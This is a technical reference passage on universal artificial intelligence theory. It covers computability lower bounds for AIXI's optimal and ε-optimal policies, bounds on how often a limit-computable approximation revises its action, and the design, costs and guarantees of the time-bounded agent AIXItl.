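This is compatible with Leike's result that AIXI follows a computable policy of one's choice on some reference machines. That result requires the policy's value to stay above a positive constant, but in the adversarial environment the value falls to 0.

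An agent that averages over a list of environments usually has to be more powerful than the environments on the list. Leike discusses the problem this causes when several such agents interact. Suppose two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed step or until its opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then always defect. The best response to such an opponent is a policy of the same kind, so each agent's list contains the other's actual policy. If we add to the lists the policy that copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be on them. AIXI has the same problem, because an environment containing a second AIXI may not be computable.

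### How far the argument reaches beyond exact optimality

The argument does not rule out a computable ε-optimal policy if ε is large enough. In the policy's adversarial environment, the value of continuing to follow it tends to 0, while the value of deviating never falls below w(μ). The policy therefore loses at least w(μ) in the long run, so it can be ε-optimal only if w(μ) is at most ε.

This puts a lower limit on the length of the program. The adversarial environment can be described by the policy's program plus a constant number of extra bits, c. If the program has ℓ bits, then w(μ) is at least 2^(−ℓ−c), so an ε-optimal program must have at least log₂(1/ε) − c bits. For any single value of ε, this is a weak condition. For example, when ε = 1/1000, the program needs about 10 − c bits, which any real program would have.

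The condition also implies that, on every reference machine, no program can take ε as an input and follow an ε-optimal policy for every ε. Suppose a program could, given any number k, follow a policy within 2^(−k) of the best. Writing k down takes only about 2 log₂ k bits, so the policy for k = 1000 has a description about 20 bits longer than the program. But any description of that policy needs at least 1000 − c bits. If the program's length and c add up to 500 bits, adding the 20 bits for k gives 520, but the total must be at least 1000. For a longer program, a larger k gives the same contradiction.

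The same reasoning rules out a program whose loss shrinks to zero over time, since its loss in the adversarial environment stays above a fixed positive number. The policies with shrinking tolerance that Leike and Hutter describe are therefore uncomputable on every machine, though they are limit computable.

In 2015, Leike and Hutter also stated the theorem for agents with a fixed lifetime. Their proof chooses a lifetime longer than the time the argument needs. But the program receives the lifetime as an input and may act differently for different lifetimes, so the environment must simulate it with the right one. A small change fixes this. At each step t, the environment computes what the program would do at that step if its lifetime were t, and gives reward 1 if the agent does anything else. An agent that always matches the computed action gets only zeros. After enough such steps, the program's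 choice with lifetime t has expected reward close to 0, while another action has expected reward at least w(μ), so the program is not optimal for lifetime t.

### Deciding the halting problem

The adversarial argument does not rule out a program that is ε-optimal for a moderate ε such as 1/9. Leike and Hutter build a reference machine on which no program is 1/9-optimal, because every 1/9-optimal policy on that machine solves the halting problem.

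Their construction starts from the ordinary mixture ξ and adds an environment ν. Number all programs, and let the *label* of program n be a run of n ones followed by a zero. The environment ν behaves exactly like ξ until the observations spell out a label. The agent then chooses between two actions:

- The safe action pays 1/2 at every later step.
- The search action pays 1 at every later step if program n ever stops. If the program runs forever, no further percept arrives.

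The environment only needs a program that can approach its probabilities from below, so nobody has to know in advance whether program n stops. This program starts by assigning probability 0 to the rewards after the search action, and raises that probability if program n stops.

The new mixture is ξ′ = 1/2 × ν + 1/8 × ξ. It contains every environment that ξ does, with at least 1/8 of the original weight, so it is still a universal mixture. A matching reference machine works as follows. If the first coin flip is 0, the machine uses the remaining flips to generate the percepts of ν. If the first three flips are 100, it runs the old machine on the rest. Otherwise it prints nothing.

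Suppose that the observations have just spelled out the label of program n. Up to this point, ν and ξ gave every percept the same probability, so the history is no evidence for one over the other, and their relative weights are unchanged. The values of the two actions in ν are:

| | Program n stops | Program n runs forever |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Search action | 1 | 0 |

In both cases, the right action's value in ν is 1/2 higher than the wrong action's. Since ν has weight 1/2 in ξ′, this contributes 1/4 to the difference in ξ′. The wrong action may have the higher value in ξ, but by at most 1, because values lie between 0 and 1. Since ξ has weight 1/8, the right action's value in ξ′ is still higher by at least 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. A policy that picks the wrong action therefore loses at least 1/8, which is more than 1/9, so it isn't 1/9-optimal.

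This is the calculation as Leike and Hutter give it, but the weights need a correction. The numbers 1/2 and 1/8 add up to only 5/8, and the value at a history is relative to the total probability of that history. So the correct weights at the label are 4/5 for ν and 1/5 for ξ. The lead of the right action is then at least

4/5 × 1/2 − 1/5 = 1/5.

Rescaling multiplies every difference by 8/5, which widens the gap from 1/8 to 1/5. The theorem still holds for any ε up to 1/5.

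Anyone with such a policy could use it as a halting oracle. To learn whether program 1000 stops, they would look up the policy's action at a history whose observations are 1000 ones followed by a zero. If it is the search action, the program stops. Conversely, a program with a halting oracle can compute an ε-optimal policy for any mixture of this kind, so on this machine the lower and upper bounds on how hard ε-optimal policies are to compute match.

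The construction works for larger ε too. If ν has a weight of 0.99 after rescaling, the right action leads by at least 0.99 × 1/2 − 0.01 = 0.485. We can find a machine for any ε below 1/2 by raising this weight further.

The theorem depends on requiring the policy to do well at *every* history, however improbable. If the policy only has to come within 1/9 of optimal from the start, a computable one always exists. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first 21 steps carry about 89.1 per cent of the total weight, so later rewards can change the value by at most about 0.109, which is less than 1/9. Only finitely many histories are that short, so some program has the best actions for all of them built in, as with a single fixed lifetime.

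### Does the choice of machine matter?

The special machine is a small modification of the old one, so results about it are still relevant to ordinary machines. Every program of the old machine runs on the new one with three extra bits at the front, and the old machine can simulate the new one with a translation program that describes ν, which is not complicated.

A principled way to pick out natural machines would help here, but Leike reports that nobody has found one. He considers requiring short translations in both directions between a candidate machine and a trusted one, but notes that this only shifts the question to which machine to trust. He also describes Müller's 2010 attempt, which used the lengths of translations between machines to set the probabilities of moving from one machine to another. A stationary distribution of these moves would have given each machine a natural weight,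 but none exists.

The two theorems therefore leave open whether a program could be 1/9-optimal on the machine a particular researcher has chosen. On every machine, exact optimality is uncomputable, and so is any procedure that delivers arbitrary accuracy. On some machines, even an accuracy of 1/9 is uncomputable. Leike and Hutter call the result for all machines the weaker one.

### Ties in a known environment

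The lower bounds are higher for agents that know their environment. Leike and Hutter note that planning is tractable in a Markov decision process, where the agent sees the full state of its world, but undecidable in general if the agent sees only part of the state. Their own environments are more general still, because a program need only approximate their probabilities from below.

To reach Π2, they use a mixture of infinitely many environments, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, in which the agent has to compare two almost equal values. Take the question whether infinitely many pairs of primes lie n apart. In every environment, fair coin flips produce the observations until the first zero, so the label of n appears with probability 2^(−n−1). The agent then has two options:

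- The safe action pays 1 at every later step.
- In environment number i, the search action pays 1 at every later step if there is a pair of primes n apart beyond the number i. Otherwise, no further percept arrives.

Environment number i has weight 2^(−i−1). If there are infinitely many pairs, the search action succeeds in every environment, so both actions are worth 1. If only environments 0 to 9 contain a pair, the search action is worth 1 − 2^(−10). The agent breaks ties in favor of the search action, so it takes that action exactly when there are infinitely many pairs. Any other Π2 question can replace the one about primes, so this policy is Π2-hard and therefore not limit computable.

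The proof does not cover ε-optimal policies. When only ten environments contain a pair, choosing wrongly lowers the value by less than 0.001, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. The proof also depends on how the policy breaks ties. The safe action is never worse than the search action here, so always taking it is also optimal, and a trivial program computes that policy. The lower bound applies to the optimal policy that takes the search action in ties.

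### Endings that cancel earlier rewards

With the iterative value, an agent can face questions one level higher, because if the world ends at any future time, all earlier rewards are lost. Leike changes the previous construction so that the safe action gives reward 0 forever and the search action gives reward 1 at each step only as long as a series of checks keeps succeeding.

Suppose equation number n contains a parameter, and we want to know whether it has a solution for all but finitely many values of that parameter. If the agent takes the search action in environment number i, the environment checks the values i + 1, i + 2 and so on, one per step. Each solution found brings a reward of 1. If a value has no solution, the search never finishes and the agent receives no further percepts.

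Under the iterative value, the search action has positive value only if at least one environment never ends, which requires a bound beyond which every value of the parameter has a solution. Whether such a bound exists is a Σ3 question. If the agent prefers the safe action in ties, it takes the search action exactly when the bound exists. As before, the result depends on how the agent breaks ties, because the search action is never worse than the safe one and always taking it would also be optimal.

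The same device strengthens the halting result without relying on ties. In ξ′, let the safe action still give a reward of 1/2, and let the search action give a reward of 1 for each new pair of primes n apart, with each reward delayed until the next pair is found. Under the iterative value, the search action is worth 1 in ν if there are infinitely many such pairs and 0 otherwise. The weights and arithmetic are unchanged, so every 1/9-optimal policy decides the Π2 question of whether there are infinitely many pairs, and therefore no such policy is limit computable on that machine.

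The argument fails under the recursive value. Suppose there are only 49 such pairs. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 49 rewards are worth 1 − 0.9^49, or about 0.994, which is almost as much as an endless stream. The agent takes the search action either way, so its choice doesn't show whether the pairs run out.

### What "AIXI is not limit computable" covers

The lower limits differ in how much they cover:

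| Lower limit | Value | Where it holds | Which policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not computable | recursive or iterative | every reference machine | every optimal policy for ξ |
| Σ1-hard | recursive, or iterative with a fixed lifetime | a special machine | every 1/9-optimal policy |
| Π2-hard | iterative, discounted | a special machine | every 1/9-optimal policy |
| Π2-hard | recursive, or iterative with a fixed lifetime | a special known environment | the optimal policy with a certain preference in ties |
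| Σ3-hard | iterative, discounted | a special known environment | the optimal policy with a certain preference in ties |

Only the third row shows that a version of AIXI is not limit computable. That version uses the iterative value with discounting, on a specially built machine.

For the recursive value, the later versions did not close the gap between the Σ1-hard lower bound and the Δ3 upper bound. Leike and Hutter still wrote in 2017 that AIXI is not limit computable, and gave the difficulty of detecting ties as the reason. That explains why their method of finding an optimal policy is only Δ3, but it doesn't rule out a better method. In the published abstract, they claim matching lower bounds only "in most cases", a qualification missing from the 2015 abstract. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* adds no new bound for the exact policy.

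BayesExp is a related agent that follows AIXI's policy except when it expects to learn enough from exploring. Leike proves that BayesExp is Δ3. He does not know whether it is limit computable, but expects that it is not.

The existing proofs do not extend to the recursive value because the adversarial environment has to simulate the agent, and for a limit-computable policy it could only simulate the current guess at the agent's action. If it gave a reward based on a guess that later changed, it could not take the reward back, since a program that approximates probabilities from below can only raise them.

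The construction with the prime pairs has a different problem. It needs an exact tie between two actions. If we mix its environments into ξ, the rest of the mixture also assigns values to both actions, and any difference between these values breaks the tie.

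## When does a program that approximates AIXI settle on an action?

No program can compute AIXI's policy exactly, but a program can approximate a policy that comes within ε of the best value at every history. At any history, the program's preferred action may change several times before it stays the same forever. In general, no program can compute when the last change happens, but a program can compute in advance an upper bound on the number of changes.

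### The agent as a running program

Take the limit-computable ε-optimal agent, with the recursive value and a discount factor of 0.9, and give it a history h that ends just before step t. At stage k of its computation, it does the following:

1. It runs every program of up to k bits for k steps on the reference machine. For each string of percepts that extends h by at most k steps, it adds up the weights of the programs that have printed the string in response to the given actions. These sums are lower bounds on the probabilities under ξ.
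2. It plans backwards from step t + k, using the lower bounds as if they were the true probabilities. For each action, this gives the largest discounted reward that a plan starting with that action can collect.
3. It divides the result by the remaining discount weight and by its lower bound on ξ(h), which gives an estimate of the action's value.
4. It assigns each action a candidate value from a finite grid, and keeps the candidate from the previous stage unless the estimate has drifted too far from it.
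5. It takes the action with the highest candidate and follows a fixed order of preference if candidates are equal.

The *stage-k policy* maps each history h to the action chosen at stage k. If no program has printed the percepts in h by then, step 3 would divide by zero, so the policy gives the first action in the order of preference. For any fixed k, the stage-k policy is computable, since a program only has to run k stages and stop.

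The search environment from the halting argument shows how the preferred action can flip. Once the observations have spelled out the label of program n, the safe action gives a reward of 1/2 forever, and the search action gives 1 forever if program n stops and 0 otherwise. At this history, the search environment has weight 4/5. Suppose that the rest of the mixture gives both actions a value of 0.3, that the search action comes first in the order of preference, and that program n stops after a million steps. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the first programs print the label at stage 1,000 and that all estimates unrelated to program n are accurate from then on.

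| Stage | Safe action | Search action | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 999 | no estimate | no estimate | search, by default |
| 1,000 to 999,999 | 0.46 | 0.06 | safe |
| 1,000,000 onwards | 0.46 | 0.86 | search |

Until program n stops, the search action gets no credit in the search environment. If program n ran forever, the second row would continue forever. The two cases look the same up to stage 999,999.

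### The limit lemma and the time of the last revision

Two papers in the March 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* studied procedures of this kind. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) considered a machine that prints a finite series of yeses and noes, the last of which is always correct. Someone who acts on the latest answer makes finitely many mistakes, but Putnam noted that "we are never sure that we have the correct answer." He proved that such machines can answer exactly the Δ2 questions.

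*Limiting recursion* (Gold, 1965) lets an algorithm produce an endless sequence of guesses, but from some point on, every guess must be the same correct answer. The definition allows several correct answers, which suits an agent that may have several good actions. If two levers are tied for best, a program that alternates between them forever always guesses correctly but fails Gold's test because it never settles on one. The agent avoids this by keeping its old candidates until the estimates have changed enough.

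A program can approach a function in the limit exactly when a program with a halting oracle can compute it. This result, the *limit lemma*, goes back to Joseph Shoenfield's *On degrees of unsolvability* (1959), and Dartmouth's lecture notes *The Limit Lemma* (2022) prove it in two short steps.

A program with a halting oracle can find the limit of any program whose guesses converge. It first queries the oracle on whether the guess ever changes after stage 1. This is a halting question, because a second program can run through the later stages and stop at the first change. If the answer is yes, it repeats the query for stage 2, and so on. The first no shows that the current guess is final. Conversely, a program without the oracle can converge to any result computed with one. At stage s, it uses provisional answers in place of the oracle's, assuming that a program runs forever unless it has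 stopped within s steps. A computation that finishes makes only finitely many queries, and each provisional answer is right from some stage on, so the result is too.

The notes define a *modulus of convergence* as any stage after which the guess no longer changes. The smallest one is the stage of the last revision. If a program could compute a modulus from the history, it could run the agent up to that stage and take the action it finds there, so the policy would be computable.

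On the reference machine where every 1/9-optimal policy solves the halting problem, no program can compute from the history when the agent will last revise its action. For any computable rule that says how long to wait at each history, the last revision comes after the wait ends at infinitely many histories. If the rule failed at only finitely many, a program could compute the policy by storing the right actions for those histories in a list and following the rule everywhere else. It remains open whether a moderate ε leads to the same problem on other machines. But if the agent takes ε as an input, no program on any machine can compute the time of the last revision from the history and ε, because the policy would then be computable for every ε.

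An exactly optimal policy that breaks ties in a fixed order seems to need two nested limits. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975), in *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, showed that repeating Gold's limit operation gives the higher levels of the arithmetical hierarchy. If an agent chooses between two levers and takes the left one in a tie, the inner limit tests whether the right lever is better by a given margin, and the outer limit shrinks that margin to zero.

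### A limit on the number of revisions

The bound in this part was derived for this reference and does not come from the works cited here. Given any history, a program can calculate an upper limit on how many times the agent will revise its action.

Fix a history h and an action, and scale the discount weights so that the remaining ones add up to 1. At stage k, let D be the lower bound on ξ(h), and let N be the discounted reward that the agent calculates for the action in step 2. The estimated value is N/D. The derivation uses three facts:

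- **N and D never fall.** The reasons are the same as for the two parts of the best value, which a program can also approach from below.
- **N is at most D, and D is at most 1.** Any program that prints percepts after h must first print the percepts in h, so the later percepts never have more than probability D in total. Rewards are at most 1.
- **A program can find a positive number d that D eventually reaches.** It waits until some program has printed the percepts in h. This always happens, because for every finite string some program prints it. If the first such program has 20 bits, then d = 2^(−20).

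Suppose that the estimate rises by at least δ between two stages, from N/D to N′/D′. Since D′ is at least D,

N′ ≥ (N/D + δ) × D′ ≥ (N/D + δ) × D = N + δD.

Because D is at least N, this is at least (1 + δ)N. So each such rise multiplies N by at least 1 + δ. After the first rise, the ratio is at least δ, and N is therefore at least δd. Since N never exceeds 1, the number of rises R satisfies δd(1 + δ)^(R−1) ≤ 1, which gives

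R ≤ 1 + ln(1/(δd)) / ln(1 + δ).

Suppose the estimate falls by at least δ, from r to r − δ or less. N has not fallen, so D must have grown by a factor of at least r/(r − δ). Because r is at most 1, this factor is at least 1/(1 − δ), which is more than 1 + δ. D starts at d or higher and never exceeds 1, so the number of such falls is at most ln(1/d) / ln(1 + δ).

Let η be the loss that the agent tolerates at this step. This tolerance shrinks from step to step so that the total loss stays below ε. The candidates are η/2 apart, so a newly chosen candidate is at most η/4 from the estimate. The agent drops it only when the estimate is η/2 away, so the estimate must have moved by at least η/4. With δ = η/4, every change of candidate therefore requires a separate rise or fall of at least δ. The preferred action changes only if some action's candidate changes.

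With two levers, a tolerance of η = 0.2 and d = 2^(−20), δ is 0.05, and each lever's estimate can make at most 346 such rises and 284 such falls. That allows 630 changes per lever and 1,260 for both. One more revision is possible when the first real estimates replace the default action, so the agent revises its choice at this history at most 1,261 times. Each additional bit in the length of the first program found adds about 57 to this limit, and halving the tolerance roughly doubles the limit.

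At the start of the agent's life, the history is empty. Every program counts towards the probability of an empty history, so D is 1 at every stage and the estimates never fall. Each rise adds at least 0.05 to an estimate that cannot exceed 1, so there are at most 20 rises per lever. This is consistent with the general formula, which gives a looser limit of 62.

The bound does not limit how long the agent waits for a revision. N can stay the same for a billion stages and then jump because one program halts. In the traced example, the agent revises only twice, but nobody can compute from n when the second revision will come.

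The derivation does not apply to the iterative value, where N can fall because rewards already collected in a world no longer count if that world ends. This is consistent with the earlier result that, on some machines, no 1/9-optimal policy under the discounted iterative value is limit computable.

### How this compares with other bounded revisions

Computability theorists call such revisions *mind changes* and rank Δ2 questions by how many of them a program needs. *Degree Spectra of Relations on a Cone* (2014) credits this ranking to papers that Yuri Ershov published in 1968 and 1970. The main classes are these:

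| Mind changes | Questions a program can answer this way |
|---|---|
| none | computable (Δ1) |
| at most one, from no to yes | Σ1, such as whether a program stops |
| at most k, for some fixed k | combinations of Σ1 questions with "and", "or" and "not" |
| at most g(x), for some computable g | called *ω-c.e.* |
| finitely many | all Δ2 questions |

Putnam proved the result in the third row in 1965. An example for that row is deciding whether one equation has a solution and another has none, which takes at most two changes of answer. For the fourth row, *On New Notions of Algorithmic Dimension, Immunity, and Medvedev Degree* (2022) gives the standard definition, in which the allowed number of changes may depend on the input x as long as a program can compute that number.

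The bound derived above puts the agent's policy in the fourth row, because a program can compute the bound from the input, which is a history. This is a stronger result than the theorem about ε-optimal policies, which only places them in Δ2. The bound does not put the policy in the third row, because it grows with the history.

Anderson and Csima (2010), in *A bounded jump for the bounded Turing degrees*, recall the classical result that the questions in the fourth row are exactly those a program can answer with a halting oracle when a computable function limits in advance how far into the list of halting problems the program has to look. If the agent makes at most 1,261 revisions at a history, for example, the program asks the oracle whether there are at least 631 and then keeps halving the remaining range. After eleven questions, it knows the exact number. It then runs the agent until that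 many revisions have happened, and the action at that point is final.

Beyond the fourth row, the ranking continues with infinite ordinals. The program has a counter that must go down at every mind change but can start at an infinite ordinal. For example, a program may start with no limit on mind changes and have to set one only when it first changes its answer. *Nonlowness independent from frequent mind changes* (2019) points out that the answer for any single input still changes only finitely often, because no sequence of ordinals can go down forever.

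One can also count mind changes in numerical estimates, as *Approximating approximate reasoning* (2021) does for functions with values between 0 and 1. It counts one whenever a rising estimate starts to fall, or the reverse. By that standard, an action's estimated value could have infinitely many mind changes, since N/D can keep reversing direction by smaller and smaller amounts as it converges. The agent's bound is finite because the agent ignores changes smaller than δ.

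### One history at a time, or all of them at once

At every history, the agent's choice is final from some stage on. For any finite set of histories, all the choices are final from the latest of these stages on. But unless the limiting policy is computable, no stage is late enough for all histories. If stage k were, the stage-k policy would be the limiting policy, which would then be computable because every stage-k policy is.

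On the machine where every 1/9-optimal policy solves the halting problem, the errors are also large. No program can print a label longer than a million symbols in a million steps, so the stage-k policy for k = 1,000,000 has no estimates at longer labels and takes its default action there. If the default is the search action, this is wrong whenever program n runs forever. If the default is the safe action, it is wrong whenever program n stops. Either way, there are infinitely many such programs, and at each of their labels the other action's value is higher by at least 1/5. A later stage corrects some of these errors but leaves infinitely many. The loss at any given history eventually stays below ε, but the largest loss over all histories never drops below 1/5.

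However, these errors have less and less effect on the policy's value as judged from the start. Suppose that the limiting policy's value from the start is within 0.05 of the best. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 29 steps has less than 0.05 of the total weight. There are finitely many histories that short, so from some stage on, the stage-k policy agrees with the limiting policy on all of them, and its value from the start is within 0.1 of the best. A program that keeps computing will reach that stage, but it won't indicate when it has.

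An agent that has to act must stop computing at some stage, so in practice its behaviour also depends on its cut-off rule.

### A finite table that no program can be relied on to find

A finite table of actions is enough for a policy that only has to come within 1/9 of the best value, measured from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, the table covers the first 21 steps. If there are four possible percepts, it needs one action for each string of up to 20 percepts, since the agent's own past actions follow from the earlier entries. The table then has about 1.5 trillion entries, and some program has them all built in.

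This doesn't identify the table. Only finitely many tables are possible, and a program could estimate the value of each one at the start. But these estimates are lower bounds. A program can confirm that a table's value is at least 0.6, but it has no general way to confirm that no other table's value is more than 0.7.

On the special machine, a program that takes any tolerance and returns a table that is within that tolerance, judged from the start, would solve the halting problem. To find out whether program n stops, we run the reference machine until, for every sequence of actions, some program has printed percepts that spell out the label of n. This gives a positive lower bound q on the probability of reaching the label, whatever the agent does. A wrong choice at the label loses at least 1/5 of the weight that remains after the label's n + 1 steps, so the loss judged from the start is at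 least q × 0.9^(n+1) × 1/5. If we request a table with a smaller tolerance than that, it must contain the right action at the label, from which we can read off whether program n stops.

The adversarial environment extends this to every reference machine. This argument is also original to this reference. Suppose a program returns a suitable table for every tolerance. For each number j, take the table for the tolerance 2^(−2^j), and an environment that gives reward 0 while the agent follows the table and reward 1 forever after its first deviation. Writing j takes about 2 log₂ j bits, so the weight w of this environment shrinks only about as fast as 1/j².

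If the agent follows the table and receives only zeros, we can divide time into blocks long enough that the rewards after each block have at most w/4 of the discount weight that remained at its start. The probability that ξ gives to the zeros is at most 1 and never rises, so fewer than 4/w blocks can have a drop of more than w/4. One of the first 4/w or so blocks must therefore have a drop of at most w/4. At the start of that block, the rewards from continuing, weighted by prior probability, are worth at most w/4 within the block and w/4 after it, while deviating is worth at least w. Following the table thus loses at least w/2 times the share of the discount weight that remains at that point.

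The number of steps before this point grows only slightly faster than j². With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss as judged from the start is therefore roughly 2^(−j²), up to constants and a logarithmic factor in the exponent. The tolerance 2^(−2^j) shrinks far faster, so for large enough j the table's loss exceeds the tolerance. For every tolerance there is a program that prints a good table, but no single program does this for all tolerances.

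## What does the time-bounded agent AIXItl guarantee?

AIXItl has its computational limits built in, whereas the limit-computable agent needs a separate cut-off rule. At every step, AIXItl runs a set of short programs for a fixed time and takes the action of the program with the highest estimate of its own future reward. A program is included only if there is a proof that it never overestimates. Hutter introduced the agent in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and revised his account in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007). He proved that no program in the set ever has a higher estimate than AIXItl, but AIXItl can still collect much less reward than some of these programs.

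### Programs that rate their own plans

A candidate program reads the history and prints an action and a number, its *claim*. The claim concerns the total reward that the program would collect up to a fixed horizon if it chose every action from then on. In the agent's name, l is the maximum length of a candidate in bits, and t is the maximum number of computing steps it may use to choose one action. (In the formula for the best value, t was a step in the agent's life.)

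Hutter measures a program's claims against its expected reward under the universal mixture, without discounting rewards or dividing by ξ(h), the probability of the history. Dividing by ξ(h) would not change the ranking, and leaving it out makes claims easier to justify. A program can prove a lower bound on its expected reward by finding some environments that fit the history and adding up their contributions to it. If it had to divide by ξ(h), it would also need a close upper bound on ξ(h), which no program can find in general.

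Take the two lever environments again, with weights 1/4 (left pays) and 1/8 (right pays), and a lifetime of four steps. The expected rewards are the highest claims that a program with each policy can justify:

| Policy | At the start | After a left pull that pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Left for ever | 1/4 × 4 = 1 | 0 |
| Right for ever | 1/8 × 4 = 1/2 | 1/8 × 3 = 3/8 |
| Left first, then whichever lever pays | 1 + 1/8 × 3 = 11/8 | 3/8 |

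Hutter calls a program a *valid approximation* if its claim never exceeds its expected reward, at any step of any history. Without this condition, AIXItl would always follow a program that claimed one billion at every step. Running a program can't verify the condition, since there are infinitely many histories, so Hutter requires a formal proof. A program that always claims 0 is a valid approximation whatever it does. A program that makes higher claims can stay valid by checking its calculation at each step and claiming 0 if the calculation does not support a higher number.

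### The algorithm, the theorem and the costs

Besides l and t, the designer has to choose a proof length l_P and a logic system, with axioms and rules of inference, that can express statements about programs. AIXItl then works as follows:

1. Write down every string of l_P bits and check whether it encodes a proof that some program is a valid approximation. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
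2. Discard all programs longer than l bits.
3. Put a clock on each remaining program. If it has not printed a claim and an action within t computing steps, stop it, set its claim to 0 and give it an arbitrary action.
4. Run all remaining programs on the history so far. Each program can use whatever it stored at earlier steps.
5. Take the action of the program with the highest claim.
6. Receive the next percept and go back to 4.

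The first three steps happen only once. In the fourth, the programs read the actions AIXItl took, which may differ from the ones they proposed. A program that was not selected in the first 99 cycles can still be selected in the hundredth.

The optimality theorem uses an order relation on programs' claims. Hutter calls one program *effectively more or equally intelligent* than another if its claim is at least as high at every step of every history. By the theorem, AIXItl is effectively more or equally intelligent than any program that has at most l bits, uses at most t computing steps per action, and has a proof of at most l_P bits that it is a valid approximation. This holds because AIXItl's claim is the highest claim of any candidate, and every such program is a candidate.

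AIXItl needs on the order of 2^l × t computing steps per action, because there are about 2^l programs to run. If t is a million and the computer performs a billion steps per second, the times are roughly these, ignoring constant factors:

| l | Programs | Time per action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,000 | 1 second |
| 20 bits | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 40 bits | 1 trillion | 35 years |

The set-up takes about l_P² × 2^(l_P) steps, since there are 2^(l_P) strings and checking each one takes about l_P² steps. (The 2000 report had l_P instead of l_P².) A proof about a program has to include the program, so l_P must be larger than l, and Hutter expects it to be much larger. Even if l_P were 100 bits, which is too short for any serious proof, the set-up would take about 10^34 steps, or 400 million billion years on the same computer.

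On his web page for the book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), Hutter says that the factor 2^l is too large for a direct implementation. He also describes an algorithm that solves any well-defined problem almost as quickly as the fastest program for it. According to the 2007 chapter, this algorithm can remove the factor 2^l, but only by adding an even larger fixed computation time. In their textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Hutter, Quarel and Catt also approximate AIXI by sampling possible futures, as Monte Carlo AIXI does.

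### Limits on the agent or on its world

Hutter first considered a design that people often mistake for AIXItl. It replaces ξ with a mixture of environments whose programs have at most l bits and run for at most t steps, and then plans by exhaustive search. With two actions, four percepts and a horizon of 20 steps, the search covers 8^20 possible futures, or about 10^18. Hutter rejected the design because it is only guaranteed to beat agents that also search exhaustively. Such agents play chess very badly when given a reasonable amount of time, so beating them means little.

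AIXItl limits the agent's programs instead. They may use any shortcut, and Hutter still measures their claims against all environments in ξ, including slow ones. Suppose part of the task is to predict the digits of π, and a 100-bit program prints them slowly while a 130-bit program prints them quickly. The shorter program has 2^30 times the weight, about a billion. If there is a proof that both print the same digits, one of the agent's programs can run the fast program and include the slow one's weight in its claim.

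Candidates can also save work by storing results between steps. Sunehag (2026) points out in *From Grind to Grasp* that AIXI's ideal policy does not account for these savings, because it ignores the agent's own computation.

### Higher claims, lower rewards

If AIXItl picked the program with the highest claim once and followed it up to the horizon, its expected reward would be at least that claim. But it chooses again at every step, and the theorem does not cover the expected reward of the resulting mix of plans, so it does not establish that AIXItl is itself a valid approximation.

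The following example is original to this reference. An agent lives for ten steps in a world it knows almost perfectly, so we can ignore the weights. Resting gives a reward of 0.1. Pulling a lever gives no reward, but two pulls in a row open a vault that gives a reward of 1 at every later step. Program A pulls the lever until the vault is open. It claims its full expected reward at odd steps and 0 at even steps. Program B always rests and claims its full expected reward at every step. Both are valid approximations, and we assume no other candidate has a higher claim.

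| Step | A's claim | B's claim | AIXItl's action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.0 | pull | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | rest | 0.1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.8 | pull | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.7 | rest | 0.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.6 | pull | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | rest | 0.1 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.4 | pull | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.3 | rest | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.2 | rest | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | rest | 0.1 |

AIXItl never opens the vault, and it collects 0.6. On its own, B would collect 1 and A would collect 8. AIXItl is still at least as intelligent as either of them by Hutter's order relation.

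Hutter mentions the related problem that a program must be able to continue a strategy another program began. He compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through. Replacing the player between games is easier, so he expects less trouble when a task consists of loosely connected episodes.

A stricter test would prevent the failure in the example, at least for a fixed lifetime. The proof would have to show that each claim is at most the expected next reward plus the sum of the program's claims at all histories that could come next, which need no further weighting because the claims already include the weights. Program A fails this test because it claims 8 at the first step, then receives nothing and claims 0. If every candidate passes with its clock running, AIXItl's expected reward is at least its own claim. This follows by working backwards from the last step, since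 switching programs only ever replaces a claim with a higher one. The stage-k policies of the limit-computable agent would also pass if they plan up to the end of the fixed lifetime, because they calculate their expected rewards backwards too.

### Good programs that never get a turn

Hutter concedes that a program can be a valid approximation without having a proof, or one that is short enough. For example, take a program that plays well and makes modest claims, but also searches for a contradiction in the logic system and claims a billion if it finds one. If the system is consistent, the program never finds one and is a valid approximation. But a proof of this within the system would also prove that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Little is lost here, because the same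 program without the search could pass. A program whose calculations rely on an unproved mathematical conjecture may have no such substitute.

Other programs choose good actions but cannot estimate how good those actions are. A neural network trained on chess games may play well without calculating its expected reward under ξ. If we attach a claim of 0 to the network, it passes the test, but AIXItl follows it only if no other program has a positive claim. Hutter doubts that complex programs can produce good actions without any justification, but accepts that a program may be unable to turn its justification into an estimate of reward in a reasonable time.

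The theorem covers less than some of Hutter's summaries suggest. His page for the 2005 book calls AIXItl superior to any other agent bounded by time t and space l. But the theorem covers only programs with a proof that they never overestimate their expected reward, compares only those estimates, and limits the program's length, not its memory. The 2007 chapter adds that if some machine outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl will too, apart from a very large constant factor in time. That would require a version of the machine that can justify high reward estimates. It would also require that switching between programs does no harm.

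### Codes, heat and longer programs

In the 2007 chapter, Hutter asks how the agents would deal with a message encrypted with RSA, which anyone can break by finding the two prime factors of a very large public number. This is easy for AIXI because the decoding rule has a short description and AIXI's computing time doesn't count. AIXItl could find the factors during its set-up if it had enough time, but Hutter says that no practical set-up time would be long enough.

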